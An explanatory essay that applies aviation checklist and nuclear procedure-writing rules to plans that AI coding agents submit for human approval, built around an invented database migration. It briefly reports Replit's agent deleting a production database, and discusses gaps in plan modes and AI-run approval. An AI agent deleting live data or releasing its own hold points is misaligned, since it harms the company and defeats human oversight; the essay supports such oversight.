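# Writing AI plans like aviation checklists and nuclear procedures so that their hazards can be reviewed

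## Written procedures, AI plans and hazard review

Airlines and nuclear power stations write procedures for safety-critical work, and over several decades they have developed rules for writing them. Each step contains one action. Conditions come before the steps they apply to. Work stops at set points until a named party consents, and after important actions someone checks that they were done. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can run commands and change files on their own, now also write out their planned steps before they act, and a person often has to approve the plan. Airlines and regulators made their rules for the pilot or operator who carries out the procedure. It is an open question whether those rules would also help the person approving an AI plan find a dangerous step in time.

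An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A company asks an AI agent to move its orders database from server A to server B and to shut A down. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Back up the database.
2. Copy it to B.
3. Check everything looks right.
4. Switch the application over.
5. Clean up A.

An experienced database administrator could carry out these five lines safely by filling in the missing details from knowledge of the system. The reviewer (the person or system that judges a plan before anyone carries it out) cannot tell whether the agent will do the same. Line 1 does not specify where the backup will go. Line 2 leaves open whether customers can still place orders during the copying. If they can, orders that arrive between the copy and the switch will exist only on A. Line 3 does not specify what to check, what result would count as wrong, or what to do if something is wrong.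 Line 4 covers one application, but a billing system or reporting tool may also read from A. Line 5 might mean switching the server off, which can be undone, or permanently erasing its disks.

The most serious hazard comes from two lines in combination. If the agent stores the backup on A, and "clean up" means erasing A's disks, the plan destroys both the original and the backup, and any fault in the copy not caught at line 3 becomes permanent. The plan could just as well be harmless, since the same words could mean keeping the backup elsewhere and only powering A down.

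*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, one in live use, in July 2025. The paper attributes the deletion to settings that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task, so the case is evidence about access more than about the wording of plans.

### Procedures and checklists

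A procedure is a written sequence of steps for a task, with the conditions under which each step applies. According to *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures* (Degani and Wiener, 1994), its purpose is to specify unambiguously what the task is, when it is done, who does it, how they do it, what sequence of actions it consists of, and what feedback they get. Line 5 of the database plan specifies very little of this. It comes after line 4, but the reader has to guess how long after, what sign that B is working should come first, which actions make up the clean-up, and how anyone would know that it went as intended.

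Crews use a checklist in one of two ways. With a do-list, a pilot reads an item, does it and moves to the next. With the challenge-response method, the crew first sets up the aircraft from memory, then one pilot reads out each item and the other confirms that it is set. Degani and Wiener point out in *Cockpit Checklists* (1993) that a do-list takes the crew through the items only once, so if an interruption makes them skip one, no later pass will catch it. Challenge-response adds that later pass, and in both methods the pilots can watch each other.

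A checklist's protection depends on someone checking each item. Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews from the cockpit on 72 flights of one large US airline. Some pilots gave the proper response to a challenge immediately, without checking the control. Some who read the items aloud never looked up from the card. Others called several items at once, and crews tended to slip into using long checklists as do-lists. The study establishes that crews take these shortcuts, but Degani and Wiener did not design it to measure how often, and it gives no rates.

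An AI agent that works through its own plan uses it as a do-list. Line 3 of the database plan looks like a check on completed work, but it doesn't list what to check, and the agent that did the copying also judges the result.

### Where the writing rules come from

In 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed on a take-off without flaps, US accident investigators asked airlines to review their checklists. They wanted the lists to remind crews of every item critical to safe flight. The design of checklists got little attention until Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed in 1987. Wiener testified at the public hearing that he knew of no human factors research (research on how people work with equipment) into how a checklist should be designed. Degani and Wiener later searched US and Western European databases and found none. They then published a series of studies from 1990 to 1994, first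 on checklists and then on cockpit procedures in general.

An earlier study of 93 accidents between 1977 and 1984, all of which destroyed the aircraft, found that pilots' deviation from basic procedures was the leading crew-caused factor, at 33%. Degani and Wiener thought this label somewhat misleading. They wrote in 1994 that one should first ask whether the procedure suited the conditions in which crews had to use it, and whether its design or the training led a responsible pilot to depart from it. If so, better-written procedures could prevent some of the deviations.

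In nuclear power, the regulator led efforts to improve how procedures were written. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, attention turned to emergency operating procedures, which a reactor crew follows once plant conditions pass set safety limits. *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981) based its recommendations for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on established principles of presentation and a review of typical deficiencies in the procedures then in use. In NUREG-0899 (1982), the Commission recommended that each plant develop a writer's guide, a document that sets rules for writing its emergency procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later described the writer's guide as a tool for all plant procedures, including maintenance and testing, in *Good practices with respect to the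 development and use of nuclear power plant procedures* (1998).

### Plans that AI agents submit for approval

An AI agent's plan is the sequence of steps it proposes before it acts. The planner writes the plan, and the executor carries it out. In current coding agents, the same system usually does both.

Many products require users to approve each action separately. Wang and colleagues found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined, as of April 2026. They note that a single request, such as restructuring a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts, and argue that users then begin to click through them. With whole-plan approval, users make one larger decision before these small ones or instead of them.

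Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it can read files and run commands to explore before it presents a plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but review each edit by hand, or keep the agent planning. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor. Interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, so someone who approves a plan and chooses auto mode may see little else before the work is done.

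Competitors offer a similar feature. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends plan mode in the company's agent Codex for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. According to xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026), users of the company's agent can comment on single lines of a plan, request changes or approve it, even when their settings approve everything else automatically.

These modes restrict less than a user might assume. xAI warns that its plan mode blocks the file-editing tools but leaves the command line open, so a command can still write to disk during planning. In Claude Code, either the classifier reviews shell commands during planning or the user is asked to approve those outside a built-in read-only set. Sessions with permission checks switched off skip both. Command-line access matters a lot in the database example, because moving a database is almost entirely command-line work.

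Advice on the content of a plan also exists. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, counts a plan as ready for approval when it identifies eight things:

- the intended outcome and what the work excludes
- the inputs and the files to treat as authoritative
- every file or system that will change
- the steps in order
- the decisions that people still have to make
- tests or other evidence for each material result
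- side effects outside the system
- a way to roll back or recover.

The five-line database plan has the ordered steps and, on a generous reading, the outcome. Soldani's list is a practitioner's advice, not a research finding, but a reviewer using it would have found most of the gaps described above.

OpenAI goes further and supplies a template, in *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*. It instructs the planner to give exact commands with their expected output, and to spell out backups or safe fallbacks for any necessary migration or destructive operation. The planner must also write in plain prose, prefer sentences to lists, and use checklists only in a progress section. An airline or a power station would lay out the same content in nearly the opposite way, which suggests that the makers of agents have not simply adopted the older rules.

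There is little evidence about the plans that agents produce in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers 85 plan files that developers had saved in public software projects, found by screening 36,710 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The most common contents were implementation steps, files and locations, and testing. Conditions for starting a step and ways of undoing it were not among the top three. The sample is weak evidence about plans in general, because 77.6% of the files came from a single project and most plans never reach a public repository.

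### What a hazard review asks, and who reads the plan

In a hazard review, a reviewer goes through a plan step by step and asks how each step could cause harm. For "Copy it to B", the reviewer would ask what the step changes, what has to be true before it starts, and what happens if it stops halfway or runs twice. They would also ask whether B already holds data that the copy would overwrite, and whether anyone can restore that data. Other questions involve steps that are far apart in the plan, such as whether the clean-up in line 5 removes the backup from line 1. If the plan leaves out the facts needed to answer these questions, the reviewer can ask the agent, investigate the servers or guess.

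Plant procedures are checked extensively before anyone relies on them. The IAEA assumes that a typical change to a procedure takes 6 to 8 hours to research and prepare, and another 4 hours to review and approve. A plant with 4,000 to 6,000 procedures may process 200 to 300 such changes a month. Staff check that the document is administratively and technically correct, and that people can use it and it works as intended. The IAEA calls the first check verification and the second validation. (Both words also describe steps inside a procedure. A verification step confirms that someone took an action, and a validation step confirms that the action had the intended effect.) Crews then use the procedure many times, and each use may reveal a remaining fault.

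An AI planner writes its plan in seconds, for one occasion. Most of the files in the *Exploratory Study of Agent Plans* were saved once and never revised. The closest equivalent in a nuclear plant is the temporary procedure, which staff normally write for a single use, such as a one-time operation. On the IAEA's figures, preparing a change takes up to twice as long as reviewing it. When an AI drafts the plan, however, review is nearly all the human effort, and it seems unlikely that many users of a coding agent will spend four hours reviewing a plan.

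Degani and Wiener accept that no organisation can have a procedure for everything. When a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic systems, the captain asked for the procedure for controlling the aircraft. The flight engineer replied that there was none, and the crew had to improvise. An agent's plan is often improvised too, in the sense that nobody has tried that sequence of steps on that system before. This also limits the comparison, because a reviewer could wrongly assume that a plan written like a tested procedure has itself been tested.

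The executor and the reviewer also read for different purposes. An executor needs to know what to do next, and can stop if an error message appears or a file turns out to be missing. A reviewer has to decide before any of that has happened, and has to notice what the author left out. OpenAI considers both readers, suggesting that users check the agent's approach against the plan, but its standard is that an executor, whether an agent with no memory of earlier work or a human novice, should be able to follow the plan to a working result.

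Some of what helps an executor probably also helps a reviewer. A step with one action and one named target gives the reviewer something definite to question, and a missing precondition is easier to notice when the format has a place for it. Length, however, can make review harder. Degani and Wiener describe a dispute between those who want every configuration item on a checklist and those who expect pilots to skip or rush a long one. The database plan in full procedure form might run to forty steps, and a reviewer could rush through those too. Only studies of reviewers can show how often that happens.

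Clear wording also doesn't make a step safe. Suppose line 5 read "Delete the disk volume attached to server A." An executor would be unlikely to misunderstand it, and a reviewer could tell that the step is irreversible, which "clean up" doesn't show. But the reviewer would still have to think to ask where the backup is.

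## Writing each step as one unambiguous action

"Delete the disk volume attached to server A" names one action and one object, but a step usually needs more than that. According to Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016), in *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA guide for airlines, a good procedure specifies five things:

- what it should accomplish
- when, or under what conditions, to carry it out
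- who is responsible for each step
- how to do it, in detail
- how to confirm that the crew has done it properly.

The list resembles the earlier one by Degani and Wiener, and Degani worked on both. Barshi and colleagues add that the writer should be able to give all five elements for every step, even if the written procedure omits some. For example, if one pilot does every step, the procedure can name that pilot once.

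One of their examples is the step "Set hydraulic pump switch to 'on' prior to taxi." Braking and steering on the ground may depend on hydraulic pressure, which takes time to build up. Turning the switch on doesn't guarantee that there is enough pressure, or even that the pump is running. The step leaves out the need for enough pressure before taxiing and the display where the crew could confirm it.

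Line 4 of the database plan, "Switch the application over", has similar gaps. A fuller version might begin with the aim, which is for the order application to use the database on server B. After the copy has passed its check, and while the shop is accepting no new orders, the agent would point the network name orders-db at B instead of A. The application finds its database through this name. The agent would then place a test order and look for it on B. A reviewer can dispute each of these details. For instance, programs may keep using an old address for a while after such a change, so some orders could still reach A.

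### Eight types of step

Barshi and colleagues divide steps into eight types. The cockpit examples below are theirs, and the database examples belong to the invented case.

| Type of step | In the cockpit | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Read a display, or get information from the airline's dispatchers | Read how much free disk space B has |
| Information processing | Calculate the aircraft's weight and balance | Compare the free space with the size of the database |
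| Conditional branching | If the aircraft needs de-icing, go to the winter procedures | If B has too little space, go to the steps for adding a disk |
| Decision-making | Use temperatures, pilot reports and forecasts to decide how to avoid icing | Use recent order traffic to choose a time for the switch |
| Waiting | Wait 30 seconds after activating a pump | Wait until B has received the last orders from A |
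| Action | Move a switch | Power off A |
| Verification | Check that the stabiliser trim is set for take-off | Check that A is off |
| Validation | Check that all engine readings have become stable and normal | Check that new orders are still reaching B |

Decision-making steps need to be checked for hazards as carefully as action steps, even though only action steps are meant to change something. A reviewer who approves a decision-making step approves a choice that nobody has made yet. Barshi and colleagues reserve these steps for situations where the writer can't specify in advance what information the crew will need or how to combine it. Even then, they suggest that the writer list the acceptable actions and describe a general way of choosing among them.

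Line 3 of the database plan, "Check everything looks right", combines information gathering, validation and a decision, and gives no list of acceptable actions.

### Rules for wording a step

The writer's guides that NUREG-0899 recommended also set rules for how sentences are written. One example is Boston Edison's *Writers' Guide for Emergency Operating Procedures*, for the Pilgrim nuclear station in Massachusetts. The *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992), from the US Department of Energy (DOE), covers procedures used at DOE's own nuclear facilities.

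A step starts with a command. DOE's *Writing Basic Action Steps* (1992), part of the same guide, puts a verb such as "open" first, then its object, then any supporting information. Sentences with "shall", such as "The manager shall approve the completed work order", belong in requirements documents. Fuchs and colleagues recommend the same pattern, which they took from an Air Force project on maintenance instructions. The project kept sentences short to leave the reader as little as possible to interpret. In an AI plan, a command also shows that a line is a step, whereas "The old data should be removed" could be something the agent is about to do or a suggestion for next month.

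Boston Edison allows one idea per step and forbids long sentences that join several instructions with "and". Fuchs and colleagues accept up to three actions per step. The stricter rule seems better for a reviewer. With a step like "Stop the database and delete its files", the reviewer has to approve both actions together, even though only stopping the database is easy to undo.

The step must also name its object, and the name should match the label on the equipment. At five of the six plants that Fuchs and colleagues visited, the names did not always match the labels. In a database plan, the system's own identifier serves as the label. A step that says "vol-A1" instead of "the old disk" lets a reviewer look up what is on the volume.

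Each verb needs a fixed meaning, which may differ from its everyday one. At Pilgrim, to "close" a valve is to stop the flow through it, while to "shut" a breaker is to let current pass. DOE has its writers choose verbs from a list so that each means the same to everyone, and strongly recommends that each site make its own list. A later guide by Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte also includes a set of action verbs, along with common error traps. A company could make a similar list for its agents' plans, requiring "delete" for every action that destroys data and ruling out looser verbs such as "remove", "retire" and "clean up".

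Some verbs convey little even when everyone agrees on their meaning. DOE's *Action Verb List* (1992) calls "increase" almost meaningless without a qualification and gives "increase flow to maintain level above the inlet standpipe" as an adequate version.

A step that involves a quantity should state it as a number. Fuchs and colleagues found procedures without specific control positions and indicator values at four of the nine plants they reviewed. One step read "Maintain adequate pressurizer pressure." Their rewrite has the operator set two named controllers to manual and adjust them to a stated pressure. Boston Edison wants values in the units that the instrument shows, and a range of 20 to 30 inches instead of 25 plus or minus 5, so that the operator doesn't have to do the arithmetic. DOE's *Procedure Organization* (1992) has an example with both a target and a range, "35 psig (30 to 40)",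 where psig is a unit of pressure. A stated range is useful to the reviewer of an AI plan, even though the agent hardly needs help with arithmetic. The reviewer can see that a check accepting "0 to 5 missing rows" would let the company lose five orders.

Vague adverbs leave the operator to guess at a limit. Boston Edison tells writers to use few adverbs and defines "slowly" as only as fast as the operator can go while keeping the relevant readings within their limits. A step such as "Carefully copy the database" sets no such limit. Barshi and colleagues advise against negative commands where a positive one will do, because a reader who misses the "not" will understand the opposite.

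Finally, warnings and notes should not contain actions. Fuchs and colleagues found that all nine plants they reviewed broke this rule, and they argue that every action needs its own number to attract the operator's attention. A reviewer working through the numbered steps of an AI plan could just as easily overlook a deletion written as "Note: temporary files on A can go afterwards."

Their rewrite of one such note also shows a danger in making vague text precise. The original told operators to increase heat removal and add coolant "if required" when the current in a pump motor fell. The rewrite omits "if required" and has the operator watch a named meter for five minutes, then start four named pumps if the reading is low or falling. Fuchs and colleagues warn that their rewrites are illustrations and may not be technically accurate, but a planner could drop a condition in the same way. Whoever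 makes a step precise has to decide what the vague wording left open, and the finished step may not show that they made a choice.

### Naming the motion or the effect

An action step can name a motion, as in "set switch to on", or the intended effect, as in "pressurise the system". Barshi and colleagues accept both. Describing the motion clearly removes ambiguity, while naming the effect lets an airline use one procedure for aircraft variants with different controls.

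When a step describes a motion, the reviewer knows exactly what the executor will do but has to work out the consequences, which can be hard with software. "Run cleanup.sh on server A" has a command verb, one named object and no vague adverb. It meets nearly all the rules above, yet the reviewer learns almost nothing without opening the script, which may contain fifty deletions. Unlike a control-room switch, which has a fixed function, a script can do anything the agent has permission to do. To help a reviewer of AI plans, "one action per step" has to mean one change to the system, however many commands that takes.

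When a step states an effect, the reviewer can judge the goal without knowing the equipment, but the agent can choose how to achieve it. An agent could carry out "Free the disk on server A" by moving files elsewhere or by erasing them. Boston Edison's definitions suggest a way to limit that choice. At Pilgrim, to "initiate" something is to operate the controls needed to produce a specified state. The definition excludes prolonged attempts to bypass interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions), connect backup power or enter remote areas to work valves by hand. An operator who can't initiate a system by ordinary means therefore isn't authorised to try everything else. A company could similarly define "shut down" for its agents to exclude deleting disks and changing access permissions.

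"Terminate" has a looser definition at Pilgrim. The operator should preferably stop the process by the most direct action, but may use many other actions. That is probably reasonable for a trained crew, but the word would be risky in an agent's plan, especially if A is a rented server and the provider uses "terminate" to mean permanently deleting it.

A step can also state both the action and its effect. Barshi and colleagues prefer that a pilot answer the checklist item "flaps" with "position fifteen, indicated fifteen" rather than "set", because the longer reply covers both the lever and the flaps themselves. They also object to "as required", because it doesn't specify whether the system should be on or off. A database step could likewise give the exact command and then its effect: "Server A powers off. Its disks keep their data." This makes the step longer, but a reviewer who can read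 the command may notice if it and the stated effect don't match. Other reviewers still have to trust the agent's description.

### How much detail is enough

DOE's *Glossary* (1992) distinguishes low-detail steps, which give general instructions and rely heavily on the user's training, from high-detail steps, which specify every action precisely. Boston Edison bases its level of detail on what a newly licensed reactor operator knows, and lets writers omit the expected results of routine actions. The operator should be able to explain in detail how to carry out any general instruction. Before approving a plan, a reviewer can apply the same test to an agent by asking it to explain a general step in detail.

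Fuchs and colleagues thought no single text could suit both trainees and licensed operators. Trainees lose faith in a procedure that leaves things out, and experienced operators are exasperated by one that spells out what they already know. Their solution was a short list of tasks for the experienced operator, with page references to a detailed version.

They also thought that detail would help the regulator. They argued that vague steps make a procedure hard to evaluate because they give objectives instead of precise actions. With precise actions, examiners could judge whether the procedure was accurate and complete. This argument, from people who had just evaluated the procedures of nine plants, gives some support to the idea that rules made for operators also help reviewers. But they did not compare how well examiners found faults in vague and detailed versions.

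The short list in a two-level plan works for experienced operators because they already know the details, but someone approving an agent's work doesn't know what the agent intends. If the short list says "Retire server A", the deletion of the server's disk may be on a page that the reviewer never opens. Any step that can't be undone would have to appear on the short list as well.

Added detail can also hide an error. Fuchs and colleagues turned one sentence about water levels into two steps that name twelve instruments. Two of these, LI-987 for the level in a storage tank and LR-987 for the level in a sump, differ by one letter. The labels are invented, but real identifiers can be as similar, and a reviewer checking a long list could easily miss a swap. In another rewrite, a worksheet replaces an instruction to look for a mismatch between flows. The worksheet looks more rigorous, but the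 operator subtracts flows measured in cubic feet per minute and enters the result in a row headed "pounds per hour". The mistake appears both times the worksheet is printed.

Barshi and colleagues want the reasons for a procedure to go in a training manual or other separate document, and Fuchs and colleagues agree that an operator in an emergency needs to know only what to do and how. Someone reviewing an AI plan often needs the reasons too, and a plan written for one occasion has no training manual. Barshi and colleagues allow necessary extra information in a separate column. An AI plan could give the purpose of each step in such a column, which would keep the actions short.

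They also warn against writing procedures for tasks that don't need them. Pilots may come to resent such procedures and then refuse to act on their own initiative when no procedure applies. They would prescribe exact steps where variation is so risky that only one way of doing a task is acceptable. The same test can help decide where an AI plan needs detail. For example, a plan may leave the agent to choose the order in which it copies tables, but it needs to specify which disk to delete.

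### Rewriting "Clean up A"

Suppose the planner has to replace line 5 with separate action steps, and writes:

5.1. Stop the database service on server A.
5.2. Delete all scheduled jobs on server A.
5.3. Delete the network name orders-db.
5.4. Power off server A.
5.5. Delete disk volume vol-A1.

It also rewrites line 1 as "Write a backup of the orders database to disk volume vol-A1." A reviewer can now find several hazards that "Clean up A" concealed:

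- Step 5.1 cuts off any other program that still reads the database on A, such as the billing system.
- Step 5.2 deletes every scheduled job, including any that have nothing to do with orders. One of them may make the nightly backup, and no earlier step sets up a replacement on B.
- Step 5.3 deletes the name that the agent pointed at B in line 4. The application would lose its connection to the new database.
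- Step 5.4 stops everything else that runs on A, although someone can switch the server on again.
- Step 5.5 destroys the backup along with the original database, which was no more than a possibility in the five-line plan.

The reviewer can suspect some of these problems from a single step. The faults in 5.3 and 5.5 depend on earlier lines, and the reviewer can spot them because each step repeats an identifier from one of those lines. The full version of line 4 contains orders-db, and the new line 1 contains vol-A1. A text search would find both matches, provided the planner always uses the same identifier for the same thing. If line 1 had put the backup on "the local disk", the search would miss the vol-A1 match.

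The rewrite doesn't show which other programs use A, so someone still has to check the server. But it does show that the plan does more than the company asked, which was to move the database and shut A down. Steps 5.1 and 5.4 are enough for the shutdown, so the reviewer could strike out the three deletions.

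## Preconditions and hold points

With the three deletions struck out, line 5 of the database plan is to stop the database service on server A and power the server off. Both steps are clear, but safe only at the right moment. If the agent powers off A before the application has switched to B, the shop has no database. If the billing system still reads from A, invoices stop. The plan therefore has to state what must be true before each step. For a few steps, someone other than the agent should also have to agree that it is true.

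### Entry conditions and preconditions

A precondition applies to a single step, while an entry condition applies to a whole procedure and determines whether it is time to use that procedure. In an example from Barshi and colleagues, the captain calls for the Before Taxi checklist after the crew has completed the after-start procedure and before the aircraft begins to taxi.

The DOE (1992) writer's guide covers entry conditions in two places. An applicability statement specifies when to use the procedure, such as when a manager has requested a test. A section on prerequisite actions lists what the user must complete, with sign-offs, before going on. Writers should order these actions so that the user obtains every permission before operating any equipment. One suggested action is to check whether a system is in use before taking it out of service. Line 5 of the database plan left out this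 check.

The guide includes a sample procedure for welding plugs into reservoirs, which are containers that pose a radiation hazard when filled. The procedure applies only to two types of reservoir, and only when empty. The user checks that each one has been unloaded and records this on a check sheet. A supervisor then compares the serial numbers on the sheet with those on the reservoirs.

An AI planner can easily produce dozens of preconditions, most of them useless. DOE tells writers to leave out generic precautions that are inherent in the task. For an AI plan, a reasonable test is whether going ahead when the condition is false could do harm. If the network is down, copying the database to B fails harmlessly, but if B already has a database with the same name, the copy may overwrite it. The plan therefore needs to include only the precondition that B has no database with that name.

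### Observed and assumed conditions

In the hydraulic pump example, Barshi and colleagues locate the fault in the taxi step, which doesn't state that the hydraulic system must already be pressurised. A crew following the procedure as written sets the pump switch and assumes there is pressure. If the procedure named a display and a value, they would observe the pressure directly.

Waiting steps can have the same weakness. A pilot who waits 30 seconds after starting a pump still assumes the pressure has built up. In another of Barshi and colleagues' examples, the pilot waits for lights showing that the landing gear is down and locked, and so observes the gear's state. An agent's plan might say "wait ten minutes for the copy to finish" or "wait until the copy job reports it has finished".

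"The backup is complete" can also mean several things: the backup command ended without an error, a file of plausible size exists, or someone restored the database from that file and found the orders in it. Only the last shows that the company could recover its data.

Most of a plan's preconditions are about a future state, so a reviewer who approves the plan in advance cannot verify them. For example, the reviewer can look up how much free space B has today but cannot yet observe whether tomorrow's copy is complete. For preconditions about a future state, the reviewer can only check that the plan names the observation, its source and an acceptable result.

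Observations also go out of date. If a check on test equipment comes just before the equipment is used, DOE puts it in the body of the procedure instead of the prerequisites. Barshi and colleagues note that a crew could confirm that the area around the engines is clear at any point before engine start, though the timing of other actions may require a more exact point. People can walk up to an aircraft after the check, and orders can arrive on A after the agent has counted them.

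### Margins, barriers and buffers

Some conditions must stay true throughout a task. Barshi and colleagues describe three protections for them, using the landing approach as an example. A margin gives the crew room to correct a problem. A barrier is a limit at which they must stop or change course. A buffer reduces the damage if both fail.

Airlines set criteria for a stabilised approach, such as the right speed and position. If the aircraft doesn't meet them all by a specified altitude, the crew must break off the landing and climb away (a go-around). The criteria provide a margin, and the altitude is a barrier set high enough that a crew who start the go-around badly still have time to try again before reaching the ground.

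Speed works in a similar way. In one example, the crew may fly between 10 knots above and 5 knots below the reference landing speed. If they drop below the reference speed they must correct it, and if they drop more than 5 knots below it they must go around. That limit is still above the speed at which the control column shakes to warn of a stall. The barrier can also depend on both speed and height. Below 200 feet, the crew must go around at any speed under the reference unless the aircraft is already in the final flare before touchdown.

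In an AI plan, a spending limit can provide the margin. Suppose the company expects the database move to cost $80 in storage and data transfer, and sets a limit of $100. If spending goes over $80 but stays under $100, the agent may look for the cause of the extra cost and correct it. The barrier is a stop rule at $100, when the agent must end the copy and report. The buffer for the data is a backup that someone has shown can be restored.

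Limits have to allow for delay. Barshi and colleagues want limits to leave a typical crew enough time to detect a problem, identify it and recover. If a runaway copy job costs $10 a minute and the provider updates its charges once an hour, the agent could overshoot its limit by up to $600 before it sees the new charges. To prevent this, the limit would have to be lower, or the provider would have to enforce it.

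A stop rule can also depend on two measurements. While the shop is open, A may hold three more orders than B because customers have just placed them. Once the shop has closed and the copy has finished, the work should stop if even one order is missing from B.

A safeguard has to be in place before the danger arises. Barshi and colleagues suggest that a crew might start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, before a difficult approach. An agent should likewise finish and test the backup before it changes anything the backup is meant to protect.

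Barriers also need priority over deadlines. Barshi and colleagues want airlines to explicitly rank safety above punctuality, so that a late arrival doesn't count as a reason against going around. If an agent has instructions to finish by 3 a.m. and to stop when the order counts differ, the plan should specify which instruction takes priority.

### What makes a stop a hold point

The term "hold point" has a legal source in *Appendix B to Part 50*, the US quality rules for nuclear plants, which date from 1970 and were last amended in March 2026. Criterion X, on inspection, describes hold points at which a representative designated by the plant's owner must witness or inspect the work. Work beyond a hold point "shall not proceed without the consent" of that representative. The rules require the relevant documents to show any mandatory hold points, but they don't list where hold points belong.

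In DOE's example, a worker tightens the head bolts to 90 foot-pounds with a torque wrench, and work can't continue until a quality assurance inspector has signed a line at that step. EFCOG, a group of DOE contractors, lists this guide as archived in its *HPI Crosswalk with DOE documents* (2019), so the guide is a source for the definition but not a current standard.

DOE's glossary defines the term more broadly, so that a hold can also end when certain conditions exist or when the user has notified someone. The narrower meaning in Criterion X is safer for AI plans, because an agent that judges for itself whether a condition exists can release itself from the hold.

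A pause ends when time runs out or an event occurs, and nobody has to consent. A warning doesn't stop the work. DOE says warnings should describe the hazard, its consequences and any critical timing, without giving instructions. The sample welding procedure breaks this rule with the precaution "Do not bring filled reservoirs into Building 618." The protection comes mainly from a later step, in which the user checks that each reservoir is empty. "Caution: this will permanently delete data" would be similarly weak in an agent's plan, since the agent can write the warning and then immediately delete the data.

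#### Who may release a hold, and on what evidence

Under Criterion X, the inspector can't be the person who did the work. Criterion I requires that people with quality assurance duties have enough authority to raise problems, and enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. DOE mentions inspectors from quality assurance, engineering and health physics (radiation protection). For the database move, these criteria rule out the agent as inspector, and probably a project manager whose bonus depends on finishing the move this month. A second AI model could release some holds, but its approval adds little if it reads only the agent's own summary.

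The plan must also name the person who may release a hold. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, requires an explicit answer to who may approve or revoke an action. It also bars agents from delegating more authority than they have, so a helper agent couldn't release a hold that the main agent has no right to release.

The evidence should let the inspector reach a definite answer. In DOE's sample procedure, a worker seals used parts in a can and bags the can. A health physicist then checks the contamination and escaping gas against numerical limits, and marks, initials and dates the label. If either reading is over its limit, the worker stops and contacts a supervisor. If the health physicist clears the package, the worker moves it to another room. This step isn't labeled a hold point, but it has everything a hold point needs, including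 instructions for what to do if the package isn't cleared.

An agent that stops and asks "Everything went well. Shall I continue?" gives the reviewer none of this. The reviewer needs the readings, preferably directly from the servers rather than from the agent's account. The limits must also be correct. One step in DOE's sample gives the acceptable range for a force of 1,000 pounds as 9,950 to 1,050, while a later table has the correct range of 950 to 1,050.

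Approvals also expire. In DOE's example, a test that slips to a later shift needs new approvals from the shift manager, the control room operator and the shift technical engineer. If a reviewer releases a database hold on Friday and the agent continues on Monday, orders placed over the weekend may have invalidated the evidence the reviewer relied on. The agent should repeat any check whose result could have changed while it was waiting.

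Finally, a safeguard has to prevent the executor from passing the hold by mistake. Criterion XIV calls for stamps, tags or labels that show which items have passed inspection, and for tags on valves and switches to prevent inadvertent operation. With software, the company can go further and block the executor from powering off A until the named person grants permission. Sharma and Shah argue for such controls before an action because its side effects may already have occurred by the time a filter checks the agent's output.

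### Where to put hold points

Criterion X doesn't specify where to put hold points, so an AI plan needs its own method for placing them. The planner, or a reviewer correcting the plan, can put one before each step that can't be undone, before each step that affects outsiders, and after the first test of any assumption that later steps depend on.

Irreversible steps are not always as obvious as deleting a disk. Pointing the network name orders-db at B is reversible while the shop remains closed. Once the shop has reopened and customers have placed orders on B, going back to A would lose those orders unless someone copied them across. The agent can therefore switch the name without a hold, but the plan needs one just before the shop reopens.

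Outsiders are people who have not agreed to the plan and may not know about it. Stopping the database on A could affect the billing department, and a test order could charge a real card or send goods to a real address. The person who releases a hold on such a step should be able to speak for the people it affects. A database administrator, for example, may not know which reports the finance staff run.

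An assumption needs a hold after its first test, because before the test the reviewer would have no more evidence than when approving the plan. For example, everyone is assuming that the copy is complete until the agent has counted the orders on both servers. In DOE's bolt example, the inspection likewise comes after the tightening and before the next step.

A plan will usually need fewer holds than it has marks. If the original database stays intact on A, a faulty backup and a faulty copy are both harmless until the shop reopens, so one hold just before reopening can cover both. Changing a step may also remove the need for a hold. For example, keeping A's disks for 90 days makes a mistaken shutdown recoverable, which may protect the company better than asking someone to approve their deletion tonight.

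### What a hold is worth

The value of a hold depends on the chance that something is wrong, the resulting loss, and the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the copy is faulty, that reopening the shop on a faulty copy would cost $50,000, and that the reviewer catches 60% of such faults in time. Without a hold, the expected loss is 2% of $50,000, or $1,000. The hold is worth:

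0.02 × $50,000 × 0.60 = $600

The company should stop for the review if doing so costs less than $600. Suppose the shop loses $900 an hour while it is closed, and the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour. If the reviewer is standing by and takes 15 minutes, the review costs $225 in lost sales and $25 for the reviewer's time, a total of $250. If the reviewer is asleep and the shop stays closed for an hour, the lost sales alone come to $900, which is more than the hold is worth.

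Reviewers also stop some good work. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one sound copy in twenty, and each refusal wastes $1,000 of preparation, false alarms cost another $49 on average (0.98 × 0.05 × $1,000). The hold is still worthwhile if the reviewer is standing by.

These figures are all invented, and the 2% would be the hardest to estimate for a plan that nobody has run. If it were 0.2%, the hold would be worth only $60. The possible loss is usually easier to estimate than the probability, so it makes sense to rank steps by loss first. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt the company, which might reasonably pay far more than $600 to avoid it.

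#### When holds multiply

Each further hold for the same error saves less. After the first review, $400 of the expected $1,000 loss remains. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, independently of the first, removes $240, and a third removes $96. Reviewers who look at the same order counts aren't independent, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead the others.

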